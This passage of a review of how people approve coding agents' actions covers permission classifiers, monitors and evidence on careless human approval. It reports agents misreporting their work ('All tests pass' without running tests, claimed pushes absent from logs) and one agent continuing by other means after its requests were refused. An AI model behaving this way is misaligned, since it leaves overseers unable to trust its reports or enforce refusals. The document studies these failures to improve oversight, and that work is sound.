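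They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make oversight even worse. Checkers could have a similar problem, because a classifier trained to predict what users approve would also learn from their careless approvals.

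Evidence from other fields supports their argument. Tiered drug alerts and redesigned browser warnings were both associated with people heeding them more, so poor results with one design don't prove that people can't review requests well. But many people still ignored the better designs, and some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would take more time than people have. Nobody can write down what they expect before each of several hundred commands, so a system has to remove most of the requests first, and a classifier is one way to do that.

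The disagreement is therefore mainly about actions that remain doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues would save people's attention for those, whereas auto mode usually has the agent look for another route. That works well if the agent finds a plainly safe one, but if the user wanted the original action, the agent may settle for something less useful when a short question would have resolved the doubt.

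### Prediction is not permission

Another objection would apply even if the classifier were never wrong about what users want. On this view, correctly predicting that a user would approve an action doesn't authorize it, just as an assistant who can predict which contracts a director will sign has no right to sign them. Only the user can give permission, and a transcript can only contain evidence that they did.

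But the director can let the assistant sign certain contracts, and a user who turns on auto mode does much the same. The user is then responsible for the decision to delegate, even without seeing each action. This reply is weaker when the user never chose to delegate. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a widely used code editor, and Anthropic tells users about it in a notice the first time. Someone who dismisses the notice hasn't clearly accepted responsibility for whatever the classifier allows.

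Users also can't authorise everything they want. A user may want to delete a colleague's branch but have no right to. Both companies' products already limit what users can authorise. A Codex user can ask for one retry of a refused action, but OpenAI notes that the reviewer can refuse again if policy doesn't let the user overrule the refusal. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending an organisation's code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks.

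Machines can help check whether an action is authorized when someone has written down who may do what, though language models don't always apply such records correctly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested this with 40 scenarios, each in four versions. A model asked directly judged all four versions correctly in 22 scenarios, and the best of the four methods tested did so in 34. Where possible, it is safer to have ordinary software enforce the written rules and leave the language model to handle cases the rules don't cover.

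Responsibility is a stronger reason to keep a person involved because, unlike a classifier, a person can apologise to the colleague, compensate them or lose their job. But a person who clicks "allow" without reading hasn't really made the decision. Naming a person as the approver of every action gives the organisation somebody to blame without making the actions safer. Responsibility is therefore a reason to ask a person only when they have enough time and information to decide, and the power to refuse.

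### What the record contains

A machine can infer much of what a user intended from the conversation. If the user has written "don't push", auto mode treats this as a reason to block any push until the user lifts the ban. Anthropic warns that shortening a long conversation can remove such a message, as happened to Yue's instruction about the inbox. A user who needs certainty should therefore set a deny rule. A machine can also infer that the user approves the ordinary steps of a task. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug has agreed to let it read the code, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

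Other inferences are guesses about what most people want. In March 2026, Anthropic listed pushing changes directly to a project's main branch as something auto mode should block. By November, the default rules allowed it in the project the user was working on, subject to checks on what the push contained. This policy change applied to everyone, so it didn't show what any particular user wanted. Such defaults are useful because most users are typical in most respects, but they don't work well for a user who has an unusual reason to object.

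That reason may exist only in the user's head. One of the 14 old branches might contain a demonstration that the user has promised to show a customer that afternoon. The user had no reason to mention it, since they didn't know the agent would look at the server. A better model can't learn this from the transcript. It might find a clue in the user's calendar, but the system would then need access to much more private information to save the user from answering one question.

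Sometimes the user had no intention to infer, because they never thought about the shared copies. A classifier can then only predict what they would say if asked. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This is reasonable for an edit that the user can reverse, but the agent should stop and ask before a deletion that affects other people.

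## Does a machine's prior check make the approver less careful?

People who know that software has already checked an action can sensibly look less closely at the things it checked. The danger is that they also become less careful about things it didn't check, including whether anyone wanted the action.

### Defects that passed the checks

Dissanayake and colleagues had their 36 participants use a coding agent to write short Python functions in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly broken for another, and wrong for the third in a way that still passed the automated checks. Participants could submit their work only after it passed these checks, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

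One task was to add up members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, which may have made them more suspicious, but practice may also have helped. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so an approval system can't rely on people to know when they need help.

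In 65 of the 71 cases they checked further instead of simply accepting the pass, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. People checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements. Telling approvers to be careful may therefore achieve little unless they also know what to look for.

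A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visibly broken one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The counts also add up to 13 fixes in 35 tasks, while the paper's overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the extra fix belongs to the smaller group, that group fixed 2 of 11, and the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

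Every participant had automated checks, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more defects without them. Finding out would require a comparison with people who review without automated checks.

### Checking after a machine and checking alone

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 boards, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

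Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at almost all of it. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, an approval system couldn't detect the problem by measuring how long people spend on a request. But the study was small, and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

The robot was still useful. It had marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last 80 boards, so a person who kept those marks and found 3.3 more would finish with about 22, compared with about 19 for people working alone.

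A false all-clear had a larger effect on radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without help and then with what they believed were AI results. The researchers had in fact chosen the results, and labelled four patients who had lung cancer "Normal". The radiologists failed to recommend a further scan for these patients in 2.7% of readings without the label and in 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. Each rate comes from only 20 readings, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a "Normal" label is much like a note on an approval request saying that the checks passed.

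People don't always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy et al., 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. Their odds of correcting a mistake were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

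The extra corrections of the AI were mainly of false alarms, which are easier to correct than missed cancers because a mark shows the radiologist where to look. An approver has the same advantage when reviewing actions that a machine has flagged, but not when reviewing actions it has passed.

Records from software projects are less clear, because so much else changes at the same time. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined six large projects that adopted automated testing, to see whether reviewers then paid less attention to the tests themselves. Reviewers commented on fewer test files in two projects, but the average across all six didn't change significantly. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI review spread from about 19% to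 84%. But the number of changes was rising, and the company also began to approve some automatically, so the share could have fallen without reviewers becoming complacent.

A prior check can also change what people look for. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews before doing their own. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

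### How careless would people have to become?

Suppose that a person checking alone misses a share h₀ of unwanted actions. A machine then starts checking first, with a miss rate of m, and the person misses a share h₁ of whatever the machine lets through. If the person can't overrule the machine's blocks, the share of unwanted actions that get past both is m × h₁. The machine does more harm than good only if

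m × h₁ > h₀.

In this part of the circuit-board experiment, the robot missed 5 of 24 defects, or 21%. People working alone missed about 15% of those five, and people working after the robot missed 34%. Together, the robot and a person missed about 7% of all the defects (34% of 21%), which is still fewer than a person alone.

Prior checks are riskier for careful experts, such as the radiologists, than for people who already miss most problems. If a radiologist misses 2.7% of cancers when working alone and 33% after a machine's false all-clear, a machine that misses more than about 8% of cancers would make the final result worse. The radiology figures come from only four X-rays. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so any check that stops more than 14% of such commands would be an improvement, even if people then approved everything else without looking.

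### What filtering leaves for the person

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are unwanted. If sanity checks remove 60 of those, the person sees 40 unwanted actions among 9,940 requests, or about one in 250. The checks have prevented most of the harm, but the person has almost as much to read as before. The unwanted requests are now rarer, and they are harder to recognise because they too are well formed, permitted and likely to work.

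A filter designed to judge intent could instead let most actions run and send the person only those it flags. With the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026 (17% misses and 0.4% false alarms), it would flag 83 of the 100 unwanted actions and about 40 of the 9,900 wanted ones. The person would see about 123 requests, two-thirds of them for unwanted actions. The other 17 unwanted actions would run without anyone seeing them.

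The following table compares these arrangements. It assumes that people miss 86% of unwanted actions when such actions are rare, as Anthropic's testers did, and 40% when they are common, as Yan's participants did.

| Arrangement | Requests the person sees | Unwanted actions among them | Unwanted actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person checks everything | 10,000 | 100 | 86 |
| Sanity checks, then the person | 9,940 | 40 | 34 |
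| The filter blocks whatever it flags | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| The filter asks the person about whatever it flags | 123 | 83 | 50 |

These rates come from different groups of people doing different tasks, so the table illustrates how the arrangements work but doesn't predict results. The 86% rate, for instance, is for obviously dangerous commands. People might miss even more of the plausible-looking ones that pass sanity checks.

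In the last arrangement, the person makes the filter weaker. If the filter blocked everything it flagged, only the 17 unwanted actions it missed would run. The person never sees those 17 and so can't stop them, and any of the 83 flagged unwanted actions that the person wrongly approves will run too. The person is useful because they can approve the 40 wanted actions that the filter would have blocked by mistake.

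Whether that is worth the risk depends on the costs. If the person rescues r wanted actions and wrongly approves w unwanted ones, asking is worthwhile only if

r × (cost of blocking a wanted action) > w × (cost of running an unwanted action),

leaving aside the person's time. An approver with a 40% miss rate would wrongly approve 33 unwanted actions. Even if this person rescued all 40 wanted ones, asking would be worthwhile only if running an unwanted action cost less than about 1.2 times as much as blocking a wanted one. A deletion or a leaked password usually costs far more than that, while a mistaken block often costs only a retry.

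A more accurate approver could make asking worthwhile. In the breast-screening study, second readers removed 193 of the 394 false alarms raised by AI and human first readers combined, and wrongly dismissed 13 of the 316 correct findings. At those rates, an approver would correctly approve about 20 of the 40 wanted actions and wrongly approve about three of the 83 unwanted ones. Asking would then be worthwhile unless an unwanted action did more than about six times as much harm as a mistaken block.

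But people can also accept a machine's warning too readily. When Bernstein and colleagues wrongly labelled eight healthy patients "Abnormal", the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans in 80.5% to 86.0% of readings, up from 51.4% without the labels. The reason for asking a person about flagged actions is to let the wanted ones through. An approver who refuses nearly everything the filter flags does little harm, but approves very few of those wanted actions.

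A system could also use both kinds of check. If sanity checks removed 60 unwanted actions and the filter flagged 83% of the remaining 40, the person would see about 73 requests, 33 of them unwanted, and seven unwanted actions would run unseen. The 83% is probably too optimistic, because the sanity checks would already have removed many of the actions that are easiest to recognise as unwanted.

### Should a request show that the checks passed?

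None of these studies tested approval requests for agents. Seeing "Normal" led the radiologists to miss cancers they had usually caught without it, which is the closest evidence against showing approvers that a request passed the machine's check.

People can also misunderstand a check that worked correctly. The lock icon in a web browser meant that the connection was encrypted, but most phishing sites used encrypted connections too. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google found in 2021 that only 11% of study participants understood the icon correctly, and later decided to replace it with one that doesn't suggest a site is trustworthy. A green tick beside "Delete these 14 branches?" might cause similar confusion if it means that the branches exist and the account is allowed to delete them, but the user thinks it means that deleting them is safe.

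Some passing test results deserve little trust even when people understand them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which tests coding agents on software that gains features in stages, agents wrote their own tests as they worked. Even when those tests covered all the stated criteria, 45% of the stages failed separate hidden tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score doesn't mean it built what the user asked for. An approval request should therefore never present the agent's own tests as an independent check.

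A pass also means less when the check covers only part of a large action, as *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) argues about AI-generated text. If a program inspects b items chosen at random from n, and exactly one item is bad, the probability of missing it is

1 − b/n.

If one file is bad, inspecting 10 files misses it half the time when there are 20 files and 95% of the time when there are 200. Both inspections could produce the same message, "checks passed".

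Hiding the results has drawbacks too. An approver may spend time confirming a recipient's address that the system has already confirmed. It's also unclear whether hiding the results helps people find more. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other. When the second person could see the first person's marks, they searched for less time than the first but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. However, the first inspector was a person, and people might respond differently to a machine's results.

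One compromise would be to leave routine passes out of the main request but let the approver open a record of them. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked, found that students used the "verified" label as a substitute for checking. It recommends recording who checked what, and when, because a label can stay in place after the checking has become careless. It is a conjecture that this compromise would work for approval requests.

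The request could also state what the system did not check. A general disclaimer is probably not enough, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had one and still missed most of the hidden defects in the first round. The experiment had no group without the disclaimer, so the disclaimer may have helped a little. A specific statement might work better, such as "The system has not checked whether anyone still needs these branches." One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that and found the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems point out untested requirements, but didn't test the idea.

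A more radical design would ask only about what the machine couldn't settle, as in "Did you mean the shared copies too?" This focuses the approver on that question and doesn't display a pass that might reassure them about anything else. But the design is untested, and it could mislead people by omission. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2019) that when some false news stories carried warnings, readers judged false stories without warnings to be more accurate, as if someone had verified them. An approver who sees a single question may assume that the system has settled everything else, so the request would still have to mention any check that came back "unknown".

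## What should an approval request show?

### What current products show

Coding agents usually show the command they want to run and little else. When Anthropic's agent asks to run a project's tests, the request has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and a notice that it requires approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve the command, approve it and add a rule that lets matching commands run without a request, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

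Microsoft's editor VS Code also shows the exact command. The user can approve it, or skip it and send the agent a correction, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*. Users can't edit a terminal command within the request, so Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* advises them to reject a command they want changed and describe the change to the agent.

Some products have begun to explain commands as well. GitHub (2026) announced an experimental feature that adds an AI-generated risk level and a short safety explanation to these requests in VS Code. A user of Cursor, another code editor, asked for a similar feature in the forum thread *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. Someone who replied acknowledged that Cursor's request shows why the agent paused, but not what the command does. A correct explanation would help people who can't read the command.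 A risk level may help less. Doctors in Leuven overrode most alerts labelled "very severe", and a "low risk" label could falsely reassure an approver, as "Normal" did the radiologists.

The settings that control approval requests can be misleading too. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent requests or automatic review by a language model, which users could barely see or control. When Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it still created an e-mail draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval for every action. OpenAI's ChatGPT asked before every action that needed permission in an ordinary chat, but in agent mode,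 where it controls a remote browser, it opened Gmail without asking.

Creating a draft does little harm, so skipping that request may have been sensible. But people who receive some requests may assume that the agent has done nothing important without asking. A better request can't correct that impression, so the product would also have to list the actions it approved automatically.

Michael and Roesner also found that an approval could last longer than users might expect. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and old sessions kept their access when reopened. A request should therefore state how long the approval lasts.

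In their survey, Wang and colleagues concluded that no existing kind of safeguard gives strong protection while requiring little effort from users. A single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of approval requests. They found no product that checked each action against the user's original instruction, although auto mode, which Anthropic had described a month earlier, comes close. They also warned that if users can't see a check, they can't judge how far to trust it or work out why it blocked something.

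### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of these reports, part of the problem was an approval request that showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

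A harmless command can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, the approval request displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The script would change only one line. The request could have shown that line before and after the change, which almost anyone could have checked.

In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so a clearer request wouldn't have directly prevented the harm. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests lead people to let agents act without asking. This is plausible, but reports of harm can't establish it because they leave out both the people who put up with the requests and the opaque commands that people approved without harm.

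The reports are more useful for showing what a command can conceal. Among the 207 cases of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was permanent, 31% was easy to reverse and 29% took substantial work. An approver would want to know in advance where the harm could occur and whether it could be undone, but often can't tell from the command. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, which is what "~" means in a shell. A request that showed the actual target would have exposed the mistake.

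Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, mostly asks for approval after the agent has acted. It holds the agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user reviews a list of the files changed, deleted or renamed, so the user doesn't have to interpret commands. It interrupts the agent only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a private key, and the request then names the file and the operation. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond less often. The list of changes could still be long, and YoloFS can't hold back an e-mail or a deletion on someone else's server.

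### Four versions of a request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when a request shows more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four versions of an approval request. Each participant answered 12 requests, making 960 decisions in all. The scenarios involved e-mail and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. In half of them, the action would break a restriction the user had set, as in the invoice example.

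The first version gave only a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also gave the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's earlier steps.

The fourth version contained the same facts as the third, arranged around the consequence of the action. It began with the user's words and ended, just above the buttons, with a statement of what approval would do. In the invoice case, the statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The request didn't label this a violation, so participants had to compare the effect with the instruction themselves.

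| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Wanted actions approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last, mostly because of the added information. Only the last step tests the new arrangement, which may have made no difference. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the arrangement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. But their 95% credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true difference, runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of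 3.8.

This interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, which gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the other comparisons. Adding the exact arguments lowered unsafe approvals by 11.7 points, and adding the instruction and log lowered them by another 10.8. Chance could explain either step alone, but it is much less likely to explain the combined fall of 22.5 points.

The third version added both the instruction and the log, so we can't tell which helped. This matters because an instruction is often one line, while a log of a dozen steps takes a lot of reading. The first two versions also left out the user's restriction, so participants who saw them had little basis for refusing some of the unsafe actions. A colleague reviewing an agent's work may not know the restriction either, but a user who wrote the instruction ten minutes ago does, and may benefit less from seeing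 it again.

The extra information may also have led participants to refuse more actions they should have approved. They approved 110 of 120 wanted actions with the short description and 103 of 120 with the longer final version. The difference could be due to chance, but suppose that people make errors at the same rates as in the study and that ten of 1,000 requests are unwanted. With the final version, they would approve two or three unwanted actions, instead of five or six with the short description. But they would also refuse about 140 wanted actions instead of 83, and spend about nine hours instead of four and a half. The longer request therefore makes sense for a few serious actions but not for every command.

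The final arrangement seems to have saved a few seconds per decision compared with the log, although the interval for this difference only just excludes zero. Participants found the two about equally demanding. They answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the final arrangement and 76.7% with the log, but this difference is also uncertain. The final arrangement probably makes it easier to connect the steps, but people still have to read them.

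Even with the final version, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, whereas the monitor built to supply such statements missed only about a tenth of violations in its own test. The study left the monitor's verdict out of the request because showing it would have given participants more information than the log did. Seeing the verdict might have helped them catch more unsafe actions or led them to rely on the monitor when it was wrong. The study also didn't test people on cases where the monitor returns "unknown".

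### Four principles for the request

The final version follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The request quotes the original instruction, so that the approver doesn't have to compare the action with a half-remembered version of it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorded call and not from the agent's description of it.
- Compose the consequence. A single statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter.
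- Keep every claim checkable. Each part of the statement links to the events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The previous principle makes the final one necessary, because a person who reads a summary of the consequence relies on whoever or whatever wrote it. The summaries in the user study were all correct, but those from a real monitor will sometimes be wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries, to see whether people notice.

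A single statement may also be too short to explain some violations. When a violation depended on links across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the final version and 7 of 30 with the log. If an agent copies private rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into a chart and puts the chart in a presentation, one statement may not make clear how the data got there. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or explaining the links one by one. They haven't tested either, and 30 decisions per version are too few to show that the statement doesn't help in such cases.

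### When a better display only adds confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about clearer displays. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers instead of approving pending actions, but the skill is similar because they had to find an agent's mistake by reading an account of what it did.

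The first study used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three additions to an online food order when the agent had made only two, and the participant believed the log.

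The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text described the result with links to evidence, and a checklist listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. However, the researchers used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others.

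The third study tested a display that combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant step. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% (37 of 48 judgements) with the combined display and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the ordinary one. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting none of the right answers instead of two.

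When participants accepted a wrong answer, though, they were more confident in it with the new display, rating their confidence at an average of 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old one. All of these effects are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Still, an organisation that asked its approvers whether they liked a new display, or how sure they felt, might wrongly conclude that it had made approvals safer.

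### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants in the second study who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They had compared its steps with what they would have done themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake, such as reading the wrong price from the right page, and a summary of the process leaves out this kind of detail.

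A reasonable-looking process is evidence that an answer is correct only if it is more common with correct answers than with wrong ones. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are correct, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. A reasonable-looking process then raises the probability that the answer is correct from 50% to only 51%. Language models are good at writing plausible plans, so the two percentages may often be close.

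A list of the agent's steps can help a reviewer notice that one is missing. One participant found an error because the agent was supposed to look for reviews by parents but had no step for checking whether the people who wrote them had children. Participants also struggled when a summary left out the process altogether. However, a list of steps gives little evidence of whether the agent carried them out correctly.

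Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern for confidence. It matched accuracy slightly better with their final version than with the log. Chance may explain the disagreement, but the displays also got their facts from different sources. Hossain and colleagues gave participants correct statements based on recorded events. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. They suspect these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

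Two parts of the checklist seem worth keeping. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two of the 12 people in the first study had noticed this assumption. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find. One said the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence in the result. But a list of assumptions can be incomplete, and two participants in the third study became suspicious when the list was short or empty.

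### Whether the agent can describe its own work

Letting the agent explain its own action is easiest, but 62.6% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' claims with their recorded actions in SWE-chat, the collection of logged coding sessions by Baumann and colleagues. The version it used contained 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls.

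Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's final report referred to about one in 11 of its actions. This share is low partly because the reports were short and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so even a perfect report of that length would cover only 7% of the actions. They also had a language model reconstruct the log from the report alone. It recovered about a fifth of the log, which is also partly due to the report's length.

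Their finding about plans is more worrying. They reduced the agent's stated plan, its actions and its report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. If C(R, X) is the share of the report's sequence that also occurs in sequence X in the same order, they define

repair = C(R, plan) − C(R, actions).

A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the value tended to be higher when the agent departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55), so the report was most likely to resemble the plan when the plan was a poor guide to what had happened. The measure is coarse because it uses only six types of action, and the result doesn't show that the reports were false or that the agents meant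 to mislead anyone.

Some reports made claims that the log didn't support. One stated "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another claimed that the agent had sent its changes to the server, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common this is, because their attempt to measure it failed. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model agreed with the human coder on only 55. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the coder found unsupported.

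The same failure could affect approval requests if a developer has a second model check the agent's description before a person sees it, because a lenient model would approve many false descriptions. It is safer to have ordinary software fill in whatever it can look up, such as the targets and the recipient, and to label anything the agent wrote as the agent's own account.

These reports covered whole sessions. Describing a single pending command is much easier, and a description like "Run the test suite" is probably accurate most of the time. But an agent that has misunderstood what a command does will repeat the misunderstanding in its description, so the description will be wrong in the cases where the approver most needs it.

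### Rewriting the branch request

In the branch example, the usual kind of request would look something like this, with all 14 names in the command:

```
Clean up old branches
git push origin --delete fix-login old-header test-2 ...
This command requires approval.
Yes / No
```

The description repeats the user's own words, which makes the command look as though it must be what the user asked for. Someone who knows Git can work out that the command affects the server, but not whose branches these are or whether anyone could restore them. With invented details, a fuller request might read:

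> Delete 14 branches from the shared server?
>
> You wrote: "Clean up old branches."
>
> Effect: These branches will disappear from the server for the whole team. Five are yours and nine are your colleagues'. [Show all 14]
>
> Undo: You can restore 11 of them on GitHub. You could lose the other three for good at the server's next clear-out. [Show these three]
>
> The agent assumed: "Old" means unchanged for six months, and you meant the server as well as your own machine.
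>
> Not checked: Whether anyone still needs these branches.
>
> Your answer applies to this request only, unless you choose the last option:
>
> - Delete only the old copies on my machine
> - Delete only my five from the server
> - Delete all 14 from the server
> - Don't do this, but suggest something else
> - Don't delete anything from the server during this task

Nobody has tested this request as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

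| Part of the request | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user's words | Hossain and colleagues saw fewer unsafe approvals when they added the instruction and a log together. There is no test of the instruction alone. |
| The exact targets | Adding exact arguments came with fewer unsafe approvals, but chance could explain the difference. Sorting targets by owner is untested. |
| The effect | Zhong and colleagues' reports show that commands can hide effects. Hossain and colleagues' test of a statement of the consequence was inconclusive. |
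| Whether anyone can undo it | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing this, and how to do it. It is untested. |
| What the agent assumed | Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants found errors this way. There is no separate test. |
| What the system did not check | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants valued seeing what the agent hadn't found. There is no test with approval requests. |
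| How long the answer lasts | Michael and Roesner found permissions that users couldn't withdraw. Stating the duration is untested. |
| Choices beyond yes and no | Four of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for these. They are untested. |

The last two choices are based on a recommendation by Salerno and colleagues to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by other means, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A broader refusal, such as "Don't delete anything from the server", leaves the agent less room for workarounds, especially if software outside the agent enforces it.

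Some indirect evidence supports the narrower choices too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could ask users for clarification completed up to 74% more tasks than agents that couldn't. A list of choices works as a clarifying question, because it shows the user that "old branches" has several meanings. It is also quicker to answer than an open question, but it may leave out what the user wants, so the user should also be able to type an answer.

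The assumptions are the hardest part to produce. Software can look up who owns the branches and how to restore them, but the agent may fail to identify its own assumptions. A second model could compare the instruction with the command and flag that the user never mentioned the server. It might miss other assumptions, though, and the user may think the list is complete.

Approval requests can also be too long. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study still found the improved display overwhelming. The rewritten request therefore puts the question and the effect near the top and keeps the full list of branches behind a link. A request to run a project's tests in a sandbox doesn't need eight parts,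 and including that many would teach people to skip them.

The choices also have to work with binding. "Delete only my five" has different targets and a different command from the action the agent proposed. The system could prepare and check an exact action for each choice before showing the request, so that the user's answer covers what will run. Otherwise, it should treat the choice as a new instruction to the agent and ask again if the resulting command needs approval.

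## Should people approve single actions, whole plans or standing rules?

The rewritten branch request includes the option "Don't delete anything from the server during this task", which covers more than the 14 branches. This small rule could settle several later requests before the agent makes them. A system can also ask people to approve a plan for a whole task, or a class of actions before there is any task.

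The choice matters because a person can't always recognise an unwanted action from the action alone, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. A plan shows the purpose, but the agent writes it before seeing everything it will work on. For example, a person might approve "Delete branches unused for six months" before the agent finds that nine of them belong to colleagues. People approve a standing rule even earlier, before anyone knows what the next task will be.

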